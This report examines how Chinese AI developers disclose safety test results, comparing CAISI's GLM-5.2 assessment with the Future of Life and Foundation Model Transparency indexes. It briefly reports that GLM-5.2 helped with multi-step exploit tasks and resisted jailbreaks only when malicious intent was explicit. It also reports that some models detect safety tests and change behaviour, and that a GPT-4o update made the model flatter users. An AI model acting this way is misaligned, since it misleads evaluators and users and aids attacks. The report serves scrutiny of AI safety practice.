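GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on whether a request looked malicious. The centre wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks they gave it, which involve developing an attack over many steps without any stated bad intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. The biology test didn't check whether the answers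 were right, so it too is a behavioural test.

The results for GLM-5.2 and the American models aren't fully comparable because CAISI tested them differently. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, but it tested the American models' safeguards through their developers' services, with any extra filters switched on. Zhipu's own service might have blocked more. The unfiltered results are still the relevant ones for anyone who downloads GLM-5.2, though they are a best case for safety because users can remove the model's refusal training.

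NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, released the assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, 31 days after Zhipu released the model. That is faster than the 42-day median for developers' own late results. GLM-5.3 followed a month later, and CAISI doesn't appear to have published an equivalent assessment of it. The GLM-5.2 results are a poor substitute, since Axios reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a direct competitor of Zhipu, assessed GLM-5.3 in September and judged its safeguards weak.

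Government bodies have also tested models from other Chinese developers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covered several DeepSeek models in 2025 and judged them behind American models on security and performance. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint test of Moonshot's new model. The assessment describes the release of K3's weights as still to come, so people could read an outside test before they could download the model. By contrast, the launch-day scores for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came from Zhipu itself.

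An American agency has obvious reasons to look for faults in Chinese models, and the 2025 evaluation also criticised DeepSeek for censorship. But the GLM-5.2 assessment includes several findings in Zhipu's favour, which makes the unfavourable ones easier to believe.

Counting outsiders' results would not have changed SemiAnalysis's figure much, because outside testers choose prominent models, and there are few of those. If outsiders had published results for 20 releases that currently have none, counting them would raise the rate to 51/857, or 6.0%. A count of flagships alone would change much more, since outsiders mostly pick the models people worry about.

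### What silence about testing implies

A defender of the Chinese developers could argue that what a company publishes is a poor guide to the safety work it does, with GLM-5.2 as a good example. Zhipu had published nothing about agent hijacking, yet the model resisted it better than other open-weight models did. This may be luck or a side effect of other training, but more likely somebody at Zhipu worked on the problem and measured the results. If so, companies do not always publish their good results.

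There are other hints of unpublished work. Zhipu evaluated GLM-5.3 with outside partners for two weeks before releasing the weights. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* includes no test results, but it quotes a researcher who trains AI agents at one laboratory as saying they took some of their cues on safety from Western institutions such as METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models.

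A company may also keep a bad result quiet for reasons other than carelessness. A Chinese developer that announced its model could help with biological weapons would give the US government an argument for sanctions. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that export controls and blacklisting had become the chief complaint about American policy. American developers that publish such results generally face no comparable threat from their own government's trade restrictions.

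But the same account reports that China's frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not a research priority. If that's right, their private tests are mostly the content tests that the rules require. The 813 releases without published safety results are therefore weak evidence about whether Chinese companies check their chatbots for harmful answers, because the law requires many of them to do so. They are better evidence about whether companies test for dangerous capabilities, which nothing obliges them to do. Even that evidence is inconclusive, because outsiders can't distinguish a secret evaluation from no evaluation.

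Secret evaluation results, such as a refusal rate in a filing at the CAC, are nearly as useless to users as no results, because outsiders cannot compare them with their own measurements. CAISI could make that comparison for coding, the one area in which Zhipu had published results for GLM-5.2. Zhipu claimed a coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a software test that CAISI had written, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

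Passing a private safety test may also mean less than the company thinks. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports findings by Neo Research that Chinese models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus showed the most awareness of testing of any model tested, at nearly 80%, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese models. Publishing a test doesn't prevent this, but if a developer describes its test in detail, other researchers can judge whether the model was likely to recognise it, and can try a version that looks more like ordinary use.

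Keeping safety test results private does more harm when a model can be downloaded. A private test of a hosted chatbot can still protect the public if the company acts on it. Baptista and Chen, reporting on GLM-5.3, cite critics who say safeguards become harder to enforce once others can alter a model or combine it with outside tools. The people running the model then have to decide what protections to add without having seen the results. Developers of the more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives that Luong counted face the same problem, and would need Alibaba's scores as a baseline to tell whether their changes had made a model less safe.

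Companies can test the model themselves, and a bank that wants to use GLM-5.2 probably should. But a test like CAISI's takes specialist staff and expensive hardware, and it makes little sense for thousands of small companies to repeat work the developer may already have done.

In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes the same mandatory safety testing for Chinese models as for any others. This requirement would do more than a voluntary promise to publish, because it would cover companies that have never run a dangerous-capability test as well as those that don't publish their results. It would work best for models that a company sells as a service. A regulator could keep an untested model out of American cloud services, but it would struggle to stop people from running weights they had already copied.

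## How other audits measure disclosure by the same firms

Other researchers have assessed some of the same companies by grading the whole company or scoring a single model. Their findings differ from SemiAnalysis's on which companies disclose what, and they also cover American and European companies, which SemiAnalysis did not count.

### Grades for whole companies

The best-known grades are in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In July, the institute graded nine companies, including Zhipu, Alibaba (as Alibaba Cloud) and DeepSeek, which are also on SemiAnalysis's list. It chose the nine mainly by their models' April rankings on the Arena leaderboard. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model near the top at the time.

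The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. They used model cards, research papers, news reports, outside benchmarks and a company survey, which Zhipu answered but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Seven outside experts, one of whom heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The indicators have no fixed weights, so each expert decided what mattered most. The institute converted the grades to numbers, where C counts as 2.0 and F as 0, averaged them within each of six domains, and then averaged the domains.

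| Domain | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Meta | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | D+ | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | C+ | C- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | C | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B- | D+ | D- |
| **Overall score** | **0.88** | **0.87** | **0.47** | **2.28** | **1.32** | **0.33** |

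Risk assessment is the closest of these domains to SemiAnalysis's count, because the experts look for tests that a company has run on its flagship. The standard is far higher, though, with indicators that cover dangerous-capability evaluations, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, controlled trials of whether AI helps people cause harm, outside testing and review, and rewards for people who report flaws. A single toxicity score, which would be enough for one of SemiAnalysis's 31 matches, would get almost no credit here.

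Zhipu and Alibaba did best on current harms, where both beat Meta. That grade depends partly on public safety benchmarks maintained by Stanford University and others, so a company whose model scores well can get credit without publishing any tests of its own, whereas SemiAnalysis gives no credit for such scores.

The grades also take some account of Chinese law. The experts received a summary of China's AI rules, and the institute concluded that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect those rules. None of the three has published a safety framework, a document that states which risks a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Part of Zhipu's and Alibaba's scores of about 0.9 may therefore come from legal obligations that the release count doesn't include.

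Much of the index has little to do with disclosure. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and another concerns military contracts, so a company could publish a safety result for every model and still get a poor grade.

A company's grade can also change when its documents haven't. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave no company less than a D for governance. Seven months later, Zhipu and DeepSeek got an F and Alibaba a D-. The experts had little evidence to work with. Some found "not much to evaluate" at Zhipu and DeepSeek, while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. The panel had also gained a member. The lower grades may reflect how the experts treated missing evidence more than anything the companies did.

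Zhipu's F for risk assessment is somewhat dated because the institute stopped collecting evidence before Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The grade therefore doesn't account for the cyber results that Zhipu published with GLM-5.3.

### Scores for one model per company

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is more mechanical. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model adaptable to many tasks.) For the December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each with a written standard and an example of a disclosure that would meet it. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. The rest concern the model itself and what happens after its release.

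DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 and Alibaba 26, against an average of 41. IBM came first with 95, and the American companies xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Stanford (2025) reported that within a year Meta had fallen from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. By this measure, DeepSeek disclosed slightly more than Meta and much more than Mistral. Zhipu isn't in the index.

These scores cover far more than safety, including training data and energy use, so a developer could score well despite thin safety tests or badly despite excellent ones. Companies that cooperated by writing their own reports also scored considerably higher. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the research team had to compile the evidence on Alibaba, DeepSeek and four other companies itself, with an AI agent helping to find documents.

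The index uses one flagship per company, which avoids most of the problems of listing variants. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists DeepSeek's flagship as DeepSeek-R1, but it lists Alibaba's as "Qwen 3", a family with at least 14 entries under SemiAnalysis's rules. The researchers could give Alibaba a point for disclosing something about Qwen 3 without deciding which of those entries it applied to.

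Wan and colleagues found that companies usually report many evaluations for their flagship models but often leave out the details an outsider would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. This matters for interpreting SemiAnalysis's 31 results because a model that has seen the questions during training can get a better refusal score than it deserves, and that score would still meet SemiAnalysis's criteria.

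### Concordia AI's papers and risk tests

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, tracks Chinese safety work in two ways, neither of which produces a disclosure rate. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in China in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. The groups writing such papers are concentrated at universities. A university can publish a paper on jailbreaks without adding to SemiAnalysis's count, and so can a developer if the paper proposes a new method but has no results for a model the developer has released.

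Concordia also tests models itself. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes the launch of its monitoring platform, which covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia built the platform partly because developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks. According to Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, by the first quarter of 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

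This platform runs the same tests on Chinese and Western models and is a better source than SemiAnalysis's count on how risky a model is. It doesn't measure how much the models' developers publish.

### How DeepSeek looks by each measure

DeepSeek shows how far the choice of unit can change a company's record.

| Unit | What it measures | DeepSeek's result |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Future of Life Institute grade, July 2026 | F (0.47) |
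| Flagship | Wan and colleagues' transparency score for R1, December 2025 | 32 out of 100 |
| Flagship | Whether R1 had a proper safety evaluation | No at launch, yes from September 2025 |
| Release | R1 and the seven models released with it | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |

Whether R1 counts as having a published safety result depends on the date of the count. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an evidence sheet for the institute's July 2025 edition, lists how many pages developers devoted to safety tests of their flagship models. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude 4 Opus alone took up 29 pages. A 22-page technical report, almost certainly DeepSeek's on R1, had no safety evaluations. Two months later, *Nature* published a version of the R1 report that included them. That publication alone would have raised DeepSeek's count of flagship models with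 a safety result from zero to one.

The *Nature* paper may have come too late to help DeepSeek's transparency score, since Wan and colleagues finished scoring before October 2025.

SemiAnalysis's published totals combine DeepSeek with the other four start-ups, so the share of DeepSeek's releases with matched safety results is unknown. If DeepSeek had the group's average of about 63 releases and only V3 and R1 had matched results, the share would be 3.2%. Three more releases with matched results would raise it to 7.9%. Either figure is compatible with DeepSeek's F grade as a company and with the peer review of its flagship model.

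The two indexes also rank the companies in opposite orders, with the institute putting Alibaba well above DeepSeek and the transparency index putting DeepSeek above Alibaba. These rankings are compatible because a company can describe quite openly how it built its model and still have no plan for what to do if the model turns out to be dangerous. Saying only that one company "ranks higher on transparency and safety" therefore doesn't tell a reader which of these it does better.

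### No matching count for American or European companies

SemiAnalysis doesn't appear to have counted American or European releases in the same way, so readers can't conclude from the 3.6% figure that Chinese companies disclose less than others.

The American figure under the same rules might be 40% or 8%. If it were 8%, the main lesson would be that developers everywhere leave most of their small models undocumented. SemiAnalysis would still be right that the leading American laboratories publish more about cyber and biological risks, but the 857 releases would add little evidence for that claim.

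The company grades are a partial substitute. On risk assessment, all three Chinese companies got an F, lower than any American company in the index. Mistral, a French company, also got an F and came last overall. xAI got a D- for risk assessment and an F overall. The grades support the claim that Chinese developers publish less about dangerous capabilities than the leading American ones. They don't support a simple contrast between China and the West, because Mistral trails OpenAI by as much as DeepSeek does.

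A foreign count would need the same decisions as the Chinese one, and Western companies would make several of them just as awkward:

- Google released Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models, in four sizes in March 2025, each as a base model and an instruction-following version. That makes eight entries if base models count. Google's model card reported minimal violations of its content policies across all sizes but gave no figures, which would put the models among the claims without numbers. But the technical report also tested whether the models reproduced personal information from their training data. If that counts as a privacy finding for every size, Google gets as many as eight results from one short passage.
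- Meta's Llama Guard models are classifiers that detect harmful text, so they raise the same question as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.
- Mistral has separate lines of models for programming and speech. A fair list would have to include them if the Chinese list includes their equivalents.
- OpenAI gave selected partners a preview of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request before its public launch on 9 July 2026, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, describe. This poses the same dating choice as Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3, and whoever does the counting should treat both companies alike.

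The search would also have to be equally thorough. An American firm's staff will probably find an appendix in English more easily than a page in Chinese, which would overstate how open American developers are relative to Chinese ones.

### One week of OpenAI releases

OpenAI's releases in the week of 14 April 2025 show how the same rules would apply to an American company. On Monday it released three models for programmers, GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions. It published no system card for them and said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. On Wednesday it released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a system card that reported safety tests of both.

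| Model | Release date | Safety results at launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14 April | None |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 14 April | None |
| o3 | 16 April | Yes |
| o4-mini | 16 April | Yes |

Two of the week's five models were documented at launch, a rate of 40%. The rate is 50% if each launch counts as one family, and 100% if only the flagship counts, which Wan and colleagues took to be o3. About 30 days later, OpenAI opened a web page for safety scores that included GPT-4.1, which brought the number of documented models to at least three.

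This week favors OpenAI because it includes a major launch, so the 40% isn't comparable to SemiAnalysis's 1.1%. A full count would also include OpenAI's speech, image and search models and the dated snapshots it offers to programmers, many of which have no safety results of their own.

A list of named models would also miss some changes altogether. It would probably have no entry for OpenAI's 25 April update to GPT-4o, which came without a new public name. GPT-4o was the model that most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users had, and the update made it so eager to flatter people that OpenAI withdrew the change within days.

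The leading American developers probably have a higher rate than the Chinese ones, but nobody can tell how much higher until someone compiles a list of the American releases. If the American developers had 300 releases between them, they would need 11 documented models to match the Chinese rate of 3.6%, and OpenAI alone has probably passed that number. If they had 900, they would need 33, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could probably reach together.

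### Published reactions

Press coverage has mostly repeated SemiAnalysis's numbers. China Economic Review mentions the main caveat, that companies may have tested in private, but doesn't question how SemiAnalysis listed the models or matched the results. Nobody seems to have published a detailed critique of the method, and SemiAnalysis doesn't appear to have replied publicly about the missing foreign count.

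The nine companies don't seem to have objected either. That is only weak evidence that the search didn't miss dozens of safety results, because a company with two documented models out of 120 has little to gain from prolonging the news coverage.
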